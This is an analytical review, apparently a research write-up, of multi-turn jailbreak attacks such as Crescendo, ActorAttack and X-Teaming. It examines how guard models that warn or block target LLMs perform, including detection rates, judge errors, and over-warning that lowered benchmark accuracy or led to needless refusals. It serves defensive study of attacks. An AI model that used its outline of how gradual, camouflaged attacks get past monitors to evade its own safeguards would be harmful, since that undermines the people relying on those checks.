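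The strict rule can also conceal an improvement. If a warning turned an answer rated 3 into a refusal, the ASR would stay the same, because neither counts as a successful attack. This can hide only a limited improvement, because more than 80 per cent of attacks on the undefended targets already received the worst score. Even under the strict rule, at least 90 per cent of X-Teaming's attempts received the worst score despite the moderators, and a more lenient definition of success could only raise that figure.

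Errors by the judge add a further problem. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected ASR in terms of the true success rate `a`, the share of real successes that the judge recognises (`TPR`) and the share of failures that it mistakes for successes (`FPR`):

`expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)`

If the judge's error rates were constant, they would shift the figures with and without a moderator in a similar way. But a warning may change the style of an answer, for example by leading the model to add a disclaimer, and the judge may then recognise fewer of the harmful answers. If the true success rate were 85 per cent with and without a warning, but warnings lowered the judge's `TPR` from 95 to 88 per cent, the measured ASR would fall by about 6 points.

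There is no evidence that this happened in the STREAM experiment, but judges do make errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite two automatic judges that often mistook the distinctive safe answers of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful ones. They recommend that researchers report the judge's accuracy separately for each target. Kuo and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their judge.

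A judge can also refuse to score an output because the material is too harmful. In the most heavily affected set of attacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge gave no score to 197 outputs, 152 of which turned out to be successful attacks. Counting the missing scores as failed attacks would have lowered each defence's ASR by 7 to 9 points, about the same reduction as the average moderator produced in the STREAM experiment. Kuo and colleagues do not mention refusals by their judge, so the size of this problem in their data is unknown.

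### Newer target models

Both OpenAI targets are versions from April 2025, and no one appears to have published a replication on newer models by October 2026. The closest study, *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), tests a similar defence for medical conversations. A classifier reads each turn with the earlier ones and assigns it to one of five risk categories or to a harmless class. If the classifier detects a risk, the software places a tag before the user's message. The tag names the category but also states how the target model should behave, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the category name. The classifier's prompt also directs it to look for hidden intent behind claims of urgency, authority or role play.

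Newer target models may resist more attacks without a warning, which would leave fewer for a warning to prevent. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) measured how often multi-turn conversations with several target models led to harmful outcomes. Without a defence, the rate was 86.36 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, close to the rates for the STREAM targets, but only 14.39 per cent for GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The paper's own defence, a monitor trained to intervene during the conversation, reduced the rate for GPT-5 mini to 0.76 per cent, so a large reduction is still possible when the starting rate is low.

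A small effect would be much harder to detect on such a model. On GPT-4.1, warnings from Llama Guard 3 reduced successful attacks by about 7 per cent. The same proportional effect on GPT-5 mini would lower the attack success rate by about one percentage point. A replication would need roughly 8,500 attempts with the warning and 8,500 without it to reduce the margin of error to that size.

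## Does a warning written for the conversation work better than a category name?

Kuo and colleagues trained a moderator for STREAM that writes a warning about the specific conversation, and it stopped far more attacks than any off-the-shelf moderator. On GPT-4.1, it cut the average attack success rate by about half, whereas category warnings from Llama Guard 3 cut it by 6 percentage points. But Kuo and colleagues also trained their moderator to recognise multi-turn attacks and instructed it to warn in uncertain cases, and their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

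### Training the moderator

The training data started as 2,177 multi-turn attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The attack methods include ActorAttack, which is also one of the three attacks in the test, and Chain of Attack, which moves a conversation towards its goal step by step. Human raters read the prompts and responses and judged whether each turn showed an intent to attack. If it did, they chose one or more of 37 categories and gave each a severity score from 0 (harmless) to 10 (most harmful). The categories range from Human Trafficking and Cybercrime to Overfishing and Art Forgery.

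The raters knew the attacker's goal before they started. A rater who knows that the user wants a forged sick note may mark even the opening question, about what a sick note usually contains, as part of an attack. A moderator trained on such labels should flag attacks early, before the attacker has collected much information, but it may also flag ordinary questions. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, the dataset comes entirely from attacks, so its only harmless examples are the innocent-looking turns within them.

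The raters' labels give a category and severity but no reasons. To supply reasons, Kuo and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, each conversation and its labels. Claude wrote an analysis, decided whether the target model needed a warning for its next turn, and wrote the warning. They named this step after metacognition, the educational theory that people judge better when they understand their own reasoning. But Claude had already seen the label it was explaining, so its text is a plausible justification of the rater's judgement and may not match what the rater thought. The decision to warn was Claude's because the raters only scored severity and the paper gives no score above which a turn needs a warning.

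The last step was to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model about a fifth of the size of Llama Guard 3, on these texts. It went through the data once, in what machine-learning researchers call one epoch. If `x` is a dialogue and `y` is the reasoning and warning that go with it, training minimises:

`loss = −(1/|D|) · Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)`

`D` is the dataset, and `p` is the probability the model gives the next token of the reference text, given the dialogue and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Every token has the same weight, and the decision to warn is a single digit in a text that may be hundreds of tokens long, so most of the training signal comes from imitating Claude's prose.

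### What the moderator writes

In use, the moderator receives the full conversation and a prompt with instructions to write its reasoning, an alert and a warning. The prompt is stricter than the one Claude received. It includes the rule "when in doubt, choose 1" and an instruction to flag anything that could plausibly cause harm, "however remote". Claude's instructions contain neither phrase. The moderator must also quote the relevant policy, but the prompt doesn't include one, so the moderator has to make up any section number it cites.

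For the third message of the sick-note conversation, the end of the output might look like this, except that the real format puts each value in double square brackets:

```
#Alert: 1
#Warning: Signing a sick note as a doctor who never saw the patient is forgery and could deceive an employer.
```

Software extracts the warning by searching for that pattern, so the target model never receives the reasoning. Unlike "#Warning: Non-Violent Crimes", the sentence identifies the forged signature, the person the note would deceive and the reason the request is harmful. If the target model had missed the connection between the messages, the sentence would supply it, whereas the category name would leave the model to infer it.

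### The results

The table compares the trained moderator with no defence and with the same DeepSeek model before training.

| Target | Moderator | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 88% | 62% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Untrained | 82% | 58% | 98% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Trained | 18% | 14% | 90% | 40.7% |
| o4-mini | None | 88% | 66% | 100% | 84.7% |
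| o4-mini | Untrained | 84% | 62% | 90% | 78.7% |
| o4-mini | Trained | 48% | 30% | 86% | 54.7% |
| Nemotron | None | 82% | 60% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Nemotron | Untrained | 74% | 50% | 100% | 74.7% |
| Nemotron | Trained | 48% | 32% | 92% | 57.3% |

On GPT-4.1, the average ASR falls by about 43 percentage points. The 51.2% reduction in the STREAM paper's abstract is the same fall in relative terms.

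For o4-mini with the trained moderator, the paper reports an average of 58.0 per cent, but its three results average 54.7. The error could be in the average or in one of the results. For example, the average would be correct if ActorAttack's 30 should have been 40. The fall on o4-mini is therefore either 30 or 27 points, and the percentages that Kuo and colleagues report for this model are all based on 27, the less favourable figure.

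These falls are unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest is 23 points, and the margins of error are about 10 points, or about 17 on the most pessimistic assumption. The lead over Granite Guardian, the best off-the-shelf moderator, is less certain. It is 25 points on GPT-4.1, which exceeds even the wider margin, but only 15 on Nemotron. On o4-mini it is 13 or 10 points, depending on how the misprint is read. The ordinary margin there is about 11, so only the higher figure is larger than chance could easily produce.

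X-Teaming still succeeded in 86 to 92 per cent of attempts against the trained moderator. It failed 16 times in about 150 attempts across the three targets, compared with no failures without a defence, so the moderator hinders it a little. On GPT-4.1, X-Teaming accounts for about 45 of the 61 attacks that still succeeded. Repeated tries could again hide a larger effect on individual answers, but the ASR is the relevant figure for someone who wants to keep a determined attacker out.

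The training data may have given the moderator an advantage on ActorAttack, but that can't explain most of the gain. Kuo and colleagues do not list Crescendo among the sources of their dialogues, yet it fell by 70, 40 and 34 points on the three targets, compared with 48, 36 and 28 for ActorAttack. Crescendo isn't completely unfamiliar either, because Chain of Attack is similarly gradual. A harder test would use an attack with a different structure and harmful requests on topics outside the 37 categories.

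### Better wording, better detection or more warnings

The trained moderator lowered the average ASR by 39 points more than the untrained DeepSeek model did on GPT-4.1, 24 more on o4-mini and 17 more on Nemotron. The two moderators have the same architecture and size, which rules out the choice of base model as the cause. The difference must come from training or from how the researchers prompted the two.

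Training may have made the moderator better at recognising attacks, quicker to warn, better at writing warnings that the target model takes into account, or some combination of these. It may also just have taught the moderator the output format. If an untrained model recognises the danger but writes its warning in the wrong place, the software may have nothing to attach. Kuo and colleagues limit their moderator to 400 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of new text, and an untrained reasoning model might run out of space before it reaches the warning. They do not state whether the untrained model had the same prompt and limits.

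A small calculation shows how much room these explanations leave. Let `f` be the share of otherwise successful attacks that the moderator flags, and `e` the share of those flagged attacks that then fail because of the warning. Then:

`share of successful attacks prevented = f × e`

On GPT-4.1, this share is 51 per cent for the trained moderator and 7 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Suppose the trained moderator flagged 90 per cent of the attacks, which would mean its warnings worked 57 per cent of the time. If category names worked equally well, Llama Guard 3 must have flagged only 13 per cent of the attacks. If Llama Guard 3 also flagged 90 per cent, its category names worked only 8 per cent of the time. Both cases produce exactly the published averages, even though wording would make no difference in the first and would explain the whole gap in the second.

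Either case is possible. A rate of 13 per cent is within the range that Zhou and colleagues found for the first version of Llama Guard. The TRACE experiment suggests a higher rate, because Llama Guard 3 prevented about a third of the Crescendo attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and half of such ActorAttack attempts. If it worked as a filter, it must have flagged at least those shares.

In the STREAM experiment, category warnings from Llama Guard 3 prevented only 14 per cent of the successful Crescendo attacks on GPT-4.1 and 6 per cent of the successful ActorAttack ones. If Llama Guard 3 flagged as many attacks there as in TRACE, GPT-4.1 complied despite most of the warnings. The trained moderator's warnings must have worked much more often. They prevented 80 per cent of the successful Crescendo attacks, and because `f` cannot exceed 1, `e` must be at least 0.8. This is the best available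 indication that written warnings work better than category names, but it comes from comparing experiments with different targets and attackers. The trained moderator may also have warned earlier in the conversation, when changing course does more good.

The targets' accuracy on ordinary exam questions roughly indicates how readily the moderators warned. Kuo and colleagues tested each combination of target and moderator on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. With the trained moderator, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.2 per cent, or 47 fewer correct answers. With Llama Guard 3, it was 91.1 per cent. A moderator can only affect an answer by adding a warning, so the trained moderator probably warned about a fair number of harmless questions.

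Frequent warnings probably don't explain the whole result, because the untrained model seems to have warned often too. Its warnings lowered Nemotron's accuracy on the same questions from 61.9 to 52.5 per cent, while the trained moderator's lowered it only to 57.5 per cent. The untrained model probably flagged many exam questions to cause that drop, yet it prevented few attacks, so either it flagged the wrong conversations or its warnings had little effect. Alternatively, it may have given only a few warnings that were confusing enough to cause the large drop.

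Kuo and colleagues report another result that may support this conclusion, though they don't draw it themselves. With the trained moderator, Nemotron's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, rose from 80.7 to 83.3 per cent, and they suggest that the moderator sometimes contributed helpful reasoning steps. If so, the moderator must have flagged some arithmetic problems as dangerous and put useful arithmetic in the warning, because the target receives nothing else from it. The rise of 2.6 points on about 1,300 problems could also be due to chance.

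### How to test the wording

To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could keep the flags fixed and change only the warning text. They would run one guard model over recorded dialogues and save every turn it flags. They would then generate the target model's next answer to each flagged turn several times each with no warning, with a category name and with a written warning. Because the conversation up to that point is identical, any consistent difference between the answers given a category name and those given a written warning must come from the text of the warning.

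Much of the material for testing this already exists in the dataset that Kuo and colleagues published. The turns that raters marked as attacks have a category assigned by a person, and those that Claude considered risky also have a written warning. The test would need only new answers from a target model and a judge to score them.

If a written warning and a category name produce different results, two further versions of the warning would help explain why. One would be a general sentence, such as a statement that the conversation may lead to harm, with the length and tone of a written warning but none of its specific information. The other would be a written warning from a different conversation. If this worked as well as the correct one, the target model would be reacting to the presence of a long warning and not to its content. The two versions would also test the Bergeron paper's prediction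 that specific comments work better than general ones.

Comparing two answers to the same turn also reduces the number of turns that the experiment needs. Say that `n` is the number of flagged turns, `b` the number where only the written warning prevents a harmful answer, and `c` the number where only the category name does. The margin of error for the difference is:

`95% margin = 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n`

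If `b` is 50 and `c` is 20 over 300 turns, the written warning is ahead by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5. With two separate groups of 300 turns, the margin would be about 8 points. The experiment would also need harmless conversations that the moderator had flagged by mistake. A precise but mistaken warning might mislead the target model more than a vague one. If so, the written warning's advantage against attacks would come with more refusals of legitimate requests.

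Recorded dialogues leave out the attacker's reaction, so a second stage would use live attacks. In the simplest version, STREAM's moderator would attach either its own sentence or just the category name each time it raises an alert. The gain would be due to detection if the ASR with category names stayed near 41 per cent on GPT-4.1, and to wording if the ASR rose to the levels of the off-the-shelf moderators.

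### Safety rules as a warning

SafeMT, an October 2025 benchmark for models that accept text and images, comes with a moderator fine-tuned from the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The moderator predicts the user's intent and one of 17 scenarios, such as fraud, malware or financial advice. The matching safety rules then go into the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Unlike a category name, a rule states what the target model should do. For example, under the rule for financial advice, the model may give advice but should mention that it has no professional qualification.

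The benchmark contains 10,000 samples built from harmful questions with images. Another language model wrote the earlier turns of each dialogue, including the assistant's answers, and rewrote the harmful question to refer back to them. In one dialogue about plagiarism, the user first asks for creative ways to give existing texts "a fresh twist", then shares a picture of written work and plays the part of a publisher. The last message asks how to pass the result off as original. The dialogues are fixed in advance, so they cannot adapt to a refusal, unlike the attacks in the STREAM experiment.

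All 17 models in the benchmark gave more unsafe answers in dialogues than to single prompts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the ASR for five of them by number of turns.

| Target | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
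| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 29.7% | 38.0% | 50.9% | 50.6% | 53.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

Length explains only part of the increase. The instructions for writing the dialogues also call for camouflaging the harmful question, so going from a single prompt to two turns adds camouflage as well as length. That change accounts for 20 of the 35 points in GPT-4o's increase. The other 15 points, between two and eight turns, are better evidence that long conversations make a model less cautious. Most models were also more likely to answer harmfully when the malicious intent appeared near the end of the dialogue, where a moderator that checks every turn could still intervene.

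These rates aren't comparable with those in the STREAM experiment. GPT-4o mini judged whether each SafeMT answer was safe, and for most scenarios it was told to count even vague suggestions as unsafe if they might be harmful. For legal, health and financial questions, an answer counted as unsafe if it neither refused nor mentioned that the model is not a professional. For every model, more than 65 per cent of answers to financial questions failed this test, though many of them would not have harmed anyone.

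SafeMT's moderator clearly reduced the success of attacks against all the open models its developers tested except the two LLaVA-NeXT models. It also did better than LlavaGuard, an existing guard for images that was trained on single questions and answers and only partly worked on conversations. The comparison favours SafeMT's moderator, because its developers trained it on 7,000 dialogues from their own dataset and held back 1,000 for testing. Its training data therefore had the same scenarios and style of dialogue as the test, while LlavaGuard's did not. The advantage would be greater still if different versions of one harmful question were in both the training and test sets.

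A fairer comparison would use a guard trained on conversations from another source, such as *LLaVAShield*, a later guard for dialogues with images. Its developers collected 4,484 annotated dialogues and trained it to catch problems that single-question guards miss, such as concealed intent and risk that builds up over several turns. Without such a comparison, SafeMT's result could reflect better detection, more useful text or both, as could the STREAM result.

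The professional scenarios show how much the content of the warning can matter. SafeMT reports that its moderator was most useful there, because it prompted models to admit that they lacked qualifications. The rule requires exactly the sentence that the judge checks for. A category name such as "Financial Advice" would not specify that a disclaimer was enough, so the target model might refuse or answer as before. But getting a model to add a disclaimer is much easier than getting it to abandon a harmful task halfway through.

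The two LLaVA-NeXT models barely improved with the moderator. The developers attribute this to a weak ability to follow instructions, and the models became much safer after further fine-tuning on instructions. But that training was specific to SafeMT's scenarios, so it may have taught the models about safety as well as how to follow the moderator's rules. Weak safety training may also be part of the cause, since both models are built on Vicuna, which gained little from self-reminders. Neither experiment shows which weakness matters more. Either way, even a detailed warning does little for a target model that has not learned how to use it.

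Llama 3.2 had the opposite problem. Its 11B and 90B versions often simply refused when given the moderator's rules, although the developers had tried to avoid wording that asks for a refusal. They wanted answers that are safe but still useful. For example, when a user asked for a satire on why men are better suited to science than women, Qwen2-VL-7B explained that stereotypes about gender and professional suitability are outdated and harmful.

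SafeMT's dialogues all start from harmful questions, so refusing has little downside there, and the benchmark can't measure how often the rules would spoil a legitimate conversation. Liu, Kim and colleagues point out in *MTMCS-Bench* that existing tests of contextual safety often overlook how the same scene can serve both harmless and exploitative purposes. To find out whether the Llama models were reacting to the danger or merely to the safety rules, researchers would need pairs of conversations that share an image and most of their wording but differ in what the user wants.

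## If a warned model still complies, which part failed?

An attack on a defended target model can succeed in two ways. The guard model may miss the danger, so that the target never receives a warning, or the target may receive a warning and comply anyway. The first failure calls for a better guard model, while the second calls for a better warning or a more cautious target. The STREAM results don't show how often each failure occurred, because Kuo and colleagues report how many attacks succeeded but not how many each moderator flagged. Other tests suggest that off-the-shelf guard models often miss multi-turn attacks, but the measured rates vary enormously.

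### Splitting the attack success rate

Let `d` be the share of attacks that the guard model flags on at least one turn, `s0` the success rate without a warning and `s1` the success rate with one. If the guard never flags an attack, the target receives the same input as it would without a defence, so these attacks succeed at the rate `s0`. The flagged ones succeed at the rate `s1`. The overall rate is the weighted average:

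`ASR with defence = (1 − d) · s0 + d · s1`

Subtracting this from `s0` and dividing by `s0` gives the share of successful attacks that the defence prevents:

`share prevented = d · (1 − s1/s0)`

The previous section called these two factors `f` and `e`, where `f` is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard model flags. Replacing `f` with `d`, the share of all attacks it flags, assumes that flagged and unflagged attacks would be equally likely to succeed without a warning, which may be wrong.

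On GPT-4.1, `s0` is 83.3 per cent. The table shows the share prevented for three moderators, followed by the two extreme explanations for it.

| Moderator | ASR | Share prevented | Attacks flagged, if every warning works | Success rate despite a warning, if the moderator flags every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.3% | 0.07 | 7% | 77.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 66.0% | 0.21 | 21% | 66.0% |
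| Trained moderator | 40.7% | 0.51 | 51% | 40.7% |

Either Llama Guard 3 flagged only 7 per cent of the attacks and GPT-4.1 refused every time it was warned, or Llama Guard 3 flagged all of them and 77.3 per cent still succeeded, or the truth may be somewhere in between. The results fit all of these possibilities.

A large effect shows that both parts of the defence worked well. The trained moderator's results against Crescendo on GPT-4.1 imply that its detection rate and the effectiveness of its warnings were each at least 80 per cent. Against ActorAttack, both were at least 77 per cent. For Llama Guard 3 against Crescendo, the minimums are only 14 per cent, which is too low to show which part failed.

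### How many multi-turn attacks guard models flag

Separate tests of guard models could supply the missing value of `d`, but the published rates for Llama Guard 3 range from zero to 98 per cent, depending on the test set, the input and any further training.

The zero comes from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*. They used ActorAttack to expand single questions into conversations. This gave 1,515 test questions based on the public benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 3,000 based on questions that ChatGPT-4o wrote. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the harmful questions in any of the three sets, and WildGuard, another open guard model, flagged at most 2 per cent. The researchers' own detector, G-Guard, flagged between 79 and 100 per cent. G-Guard builds a graph linking each message to the people and things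 it mentions, including those from earlier messages, and a neural network uses the graph to classify the latest message.

This comparison probably understates what the existing guards can do, because they received only the user's messages, not the answers. It may also overstate G-Guard's performance, because G-Guard looks up similar labelled questions in a database drawn partly from the same benchmarks. Its perfect score on HarmBench is weak evidence. Every method's accuracy there equals its detection rate, which suggests that the set contained no harmless questions. If so, a detector that flagged everything would have scored just as well. On JailbreakBench, where about half of the questions were harmless, G-Guard also flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones, judging by its figures.

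Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, gave Llama Guard 3 much more to read: the dialogue so far, the user's latest message and the answer the target was about to give. It still missed 99.8 per cent of the attacks, which an automated attacker had carried out against commercial models in chemistry and cybersecurity. The test also included harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary. The table shows the share of attacks and of harmless conversations that each detector flagged. An attack counted as flagged only if the detector flagged it no later than the turn on which the attacker would have obtained enough information to do harm.

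| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 21.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the dialogue and the draft answer | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 58.8% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | 82.3% | 16.6% |

To build the detector TurnGate, Shen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on conversations labelled with the first dangerous turn, then used reinforcement learning to penalise flags that came too early or too late. TurnGate flagged far more attacks than Qwen3Guard with nearly the same false-alarm rate, so the other guards' low detection rates don't mean that the attacks were undetectable. However, TurnGate has the advantage of reading the draft answer, while a moderator that warns the target has to decide before the answer is written.

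The researchers kept only attacks that had obtained the harmful information, so the detection rates apply to successful attacks. These are the attacks that matter for a warning defence, since a warning can't prevent an attack that would have failed anyway. But this selection makes the test hard, because the target model had already answered these messages without detecting the danger.

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) reports much higher rates. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 long conversations, about half of them unsafe, and tested them on 2,037 samples from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. Averaged over three training runs, Llama Guard 3 flagged 75.1 per cent of the samples, Qwen3Guard 54.9 per cent and Nvidia's Nemotron guard 99.0 per cent. Llama Guard 3's rates in the individual runs were 65.8, 67.9 and 91.5 per cent, so chance in the training alone can shift the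 rate by more than 25 points. Kim gives no false-alarm rate for SafeDialBench, so some of the high rates could come from guards that flag nearly everything.

Kim mainly wanted to save computation by training guards on a condensed list of the user's messages. With this input, Qwen3Guard's detection rate rose to 93.8 per cent, while Llama Guard 3's fell to 24.1 per cent. Given the same kind of condensed input on a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 per cent of the attacks and 1.1 per cent of the harmless conversations. A guard's detection rate on one collection of attacks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

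The closest match to the STREAM set-up is the test by Shen and colleagues, which gave the off-the-shelf Llama Guard 3 the whole dialogue. If the guard also flagged only 0.2 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4.1, its warnings could have prevented almost none of them, and the measured fall of 6 points would be due to chance, which the margin of error allows. If it flagged 75 per cent, the rate Kim measured after fine-tuning, the warnings would have stopped about 10 per cent of the attacks they accompanied.

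The TRACE experiment suggests detection rates in between, about a third for Crescendo and half for ActorAttack. If Llama Guard 3 had detected attacks at those rates in the STREAM experiment, its warnings would have stopped about 40 per cent of the flagged Crescendo attacks on GPT-4.1 and 12 per cent of the flagged ActorAttack ones. Both the guard and the target model would then have failed often. These estimates are rough because each combines results from two small experiments with different target models.

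### Flags on attacks that would have failed anyway

A guard model can flag many harmful requests and still add little protection if the target would have refused most of them anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this overlap. The study sampled eight answers from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to each of 647 harmful requests, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight complied. It set each guard's threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

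In the condition where Gemma answered the most requests, it answered 340 and refused 307. The guards flagged these shares:

| Guard model | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 thus flagged about 80 requests that Gemma refused and 14 that it answered. Even a perfect warning could have changed the outcome for only those 14, or 4 per cent of the answered requests. If every warning had worked, successes would have fallen by 4 per cent. Someone who knew only that figure, and that the guard flagged 15 per cent of all requests, would use the formula above to conclude that the warnings worked little more than a quarter of the time, and would blame the target model for the guard's failure.

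A lower threshold reduces the overlap but does not remove it. When Karne allowed the four guards to flag 10 per cent of ordinary prompts, they still flagged refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on matched harmful and harmless requests helped much more, raising the share of answered requests it flagged from 24 to 89 per cent on a held-out set. All of these requests were single messages in English, so the overlap could be larger or smaller in long dialogues.

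In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared guard and target models as detectors of harmful prompts, counting each refusal by a target as a flag. They gave 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts to 15 open target models. For each target, they set Llama Guard 3's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the target refused, typically 4.5 per cent. The guard then flagged 39.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, while the targets refused 32.1 per cent.

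A warning defence uses both the guard and the target as detectors, so its benefit depends on how many harmful prompts only the guard catches. In this test, Llama Guard 3 typically flagged 19 per cent of the harmful prompts that the targets answered, and about four times that share of those they refused. These figures imply that roughly two thirds of its correct flags were on prompts that the target refused anyway, but the other third could still have been useful.

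Even that third is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it lacked certain standard refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Some of the guard's apparently useful flags may therefore have been on prompts the target had already handled safely. The study can't show how often Llama Guard 3 flags prompts that would otherwise lead to real harm.

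The overlap matters less for the STREAM results, because so few attacks failed without a defence. On GPT-4.1, only one in six did. If Llama Guard 3 flagged those 6.4 times as often as the successful ones (the ratio behind the 26 and 4 per cent above) and every warning worked, it would have flagged 14 per cent of all attacks instead of 7. Even if it flagged every attack that would have failed anyway, the figure would rise only to 23 per cent. X-Teaming always succeeded against the undefended target, so the guard had no failed attacks to flag.

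The bias could also be in the opposite direction in a multi-turn attack. The guard reads the target's earlier answers, which reveal more when the attack is working. The guard may therefore flag successful attacks more often than unsuccessful ones, and the formula would then overstate how effective the warnings are.

### How often a warned target complies

The other unknown, `s1`, is easy to measure if every harmful request carries a warning. Then `d` is 1, so the ASR equals `s1` regardless of the guard's mistakes. No published experiment appears to have done this with category warnings in multi-turn attacks. The closest are the self-reminder tests, in which every query carried the same safety text.

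Their results give three possible values for the share of attacks a warning stops. The table shows what share of attacks each moderator would have had to flag on GPT-4.1 if its warnings had worked equally well.

| If warnings work as well as | Attacks stopped | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian | Trained moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The self-reminder on ChatGPT in its original test | 72% | 10% | 29% | 71% |
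| The self-reminder on GPT-3.5 in a later test | 30% | 24% | 69% | Impossible |
| The self-reminder against the multistep privacy attack | 14% | 52% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means the trained moderator would have had to flag more than 100 per cent of the attacks, so its warnings must have been more effective than the self-reminder was in the last two tests. For Llama Guard 3, all three rows remain possible. The privacy attack is most like a multi-turn attack because it includes an earlier reply in which the model appears to cooperate. If that test is the best guide, Llama Guard 3 flagged about half of the attacks and GPT-4.1 complied with most of them anyway.

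A category warning could work better or worse than these reminders. It doesn't tell the target to behave responsibly, but the target has more reason to take it seriously because it appears only when a guard has found something wrong. The eight list attacks in the Bergeron experiment, all flagged, show that a target sometimes complies despite a specific comment, but they don't show how often GPT-4.1 would.

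Researchers could measure the effect of category warnings directly, without a guard model, by attaching the correct category name to every message in a set of known attacks and counting how many still succeed. If the ASR stayed near 77 per cent on GPT-4.1, better detection would not make category warnings effective. If it fell to 20 per cent, the moderators' missed detections would be the main problem. Warning on every message could make the target more cautious than an occasional warning does, so the result would be a best case for the wording.

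### How repeated attempts hide an effect

The decomposition treats each attack as a single event, but an attacker may try several times, and repeated tries can hide much of a defence's effect. If a defence cuts an attack's chance of success per try from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries falls only from 99.9 to 89 per cent.

Repeated attempts can also make the wrong part look responsible. Suppose that the guard flags 60 per cent of tries and that the target refuses whenever it receives a warning. Only the other 40 per cent of tries can succeed, and half of them do, which gives the 20 per cent above. If the attacker stops after the first success, three quarters of the attacks will trigger at least one warning, and 86 per cent of those will succeed. These attacks succeed only on tries that the guard missed, but the 86 per cent figure could make it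 look as though the target usually complies despite a warning.

Repeated tries may be one reason X-Teaming still succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts against GPT-4.1 with the trained moderator. If it had ten independent tries per attempt, a success rate of 21 per cent per try would be enough to reach that figure. Without a defence, it succeeded 50 times in what were probably 50 attempts, which is compatible with any success rate per try from about 23 per cent upwards. The moderator could therefore have made each try much less likely to succeed, or made almost no difference.

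Real attempts are not fully independent, because some requests are harder than others on every try. When Shen and colleagues ran live attacks against TurnGate, the attack success rate was 26 per cent after one round of five probing attempts and just under 68 per cent after five rounds. If the rounds had been independent, it would have reached 78 per cent.

Another, simpler explanation for Llama Guard 3 is that it may have flagged very few of X-Teaming's messages, since it barely hindered X-Teaming in the TRACE experiment either. The trained moderator might have had the same problem to a lesser degree. For each harmful answer, a log of the flags on each turn would show whether the guard had missed the danger or the target had complied despite a warning.

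## Is warning the model better than blocking the request?

With the same guard model and the same flags, a warning can't stop more harmful answers than a block. A block replaces every flagged answer with a refusal, so in the formula from the previous section it sets `s1`, the success rate of flagged attacks, to zero:

`ASR with blocking = (1 − d) · s0`

Warning the model gives an ASR `d · s1` higher than blocking does, so it matches blocking only if the target model refuses every flagged attack. Kuo and colleagues did not test any of their moderators as a blocker, but we can use the formula to estimate how much lower the ASR might have been. On GPT-4.1, the trained moderator's warnings left an ASR of 40.7 per cent. If the moderator flagged 90 per cent of the attacks, blocking on the same flags would have left an ASR of 8.3 per cent.

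The formula compares single answers. Over a whole conversation, blocking and warning may lead to different flags, because attackers who get a fixed refusal know at once that they have been caught and can rephrase. A warned target might steer the conversation elsewhere without making the detection as obvious. This could in principle favour warnings, although an operator can remove the advantage by ending the conversation at the first flag.

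The argument for warning is that guard models sometimes flag harmless requests. If the guard model flags the school-play sick note from the first section, blocking leaves the user with a refusal, while a warned target model can take the play into account and write the note.

### Guardian-as-an-Advisor

Huang and colleagues built their system, Guardian-as-an-Advisor, around this argument. They compare three ways to use a guard model. Let `x` be the user's query, `f` the target model, `c` the guard's verdict and `e` its explanation:

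```
Blocking:                  f(x) if c is safe, otherwise Reject(c)
Blocking with explanation: f(x) if c is safe, otherwise Reject(c, e)
Advising:                  f([Risk = c; Explanation = e] + x)
```

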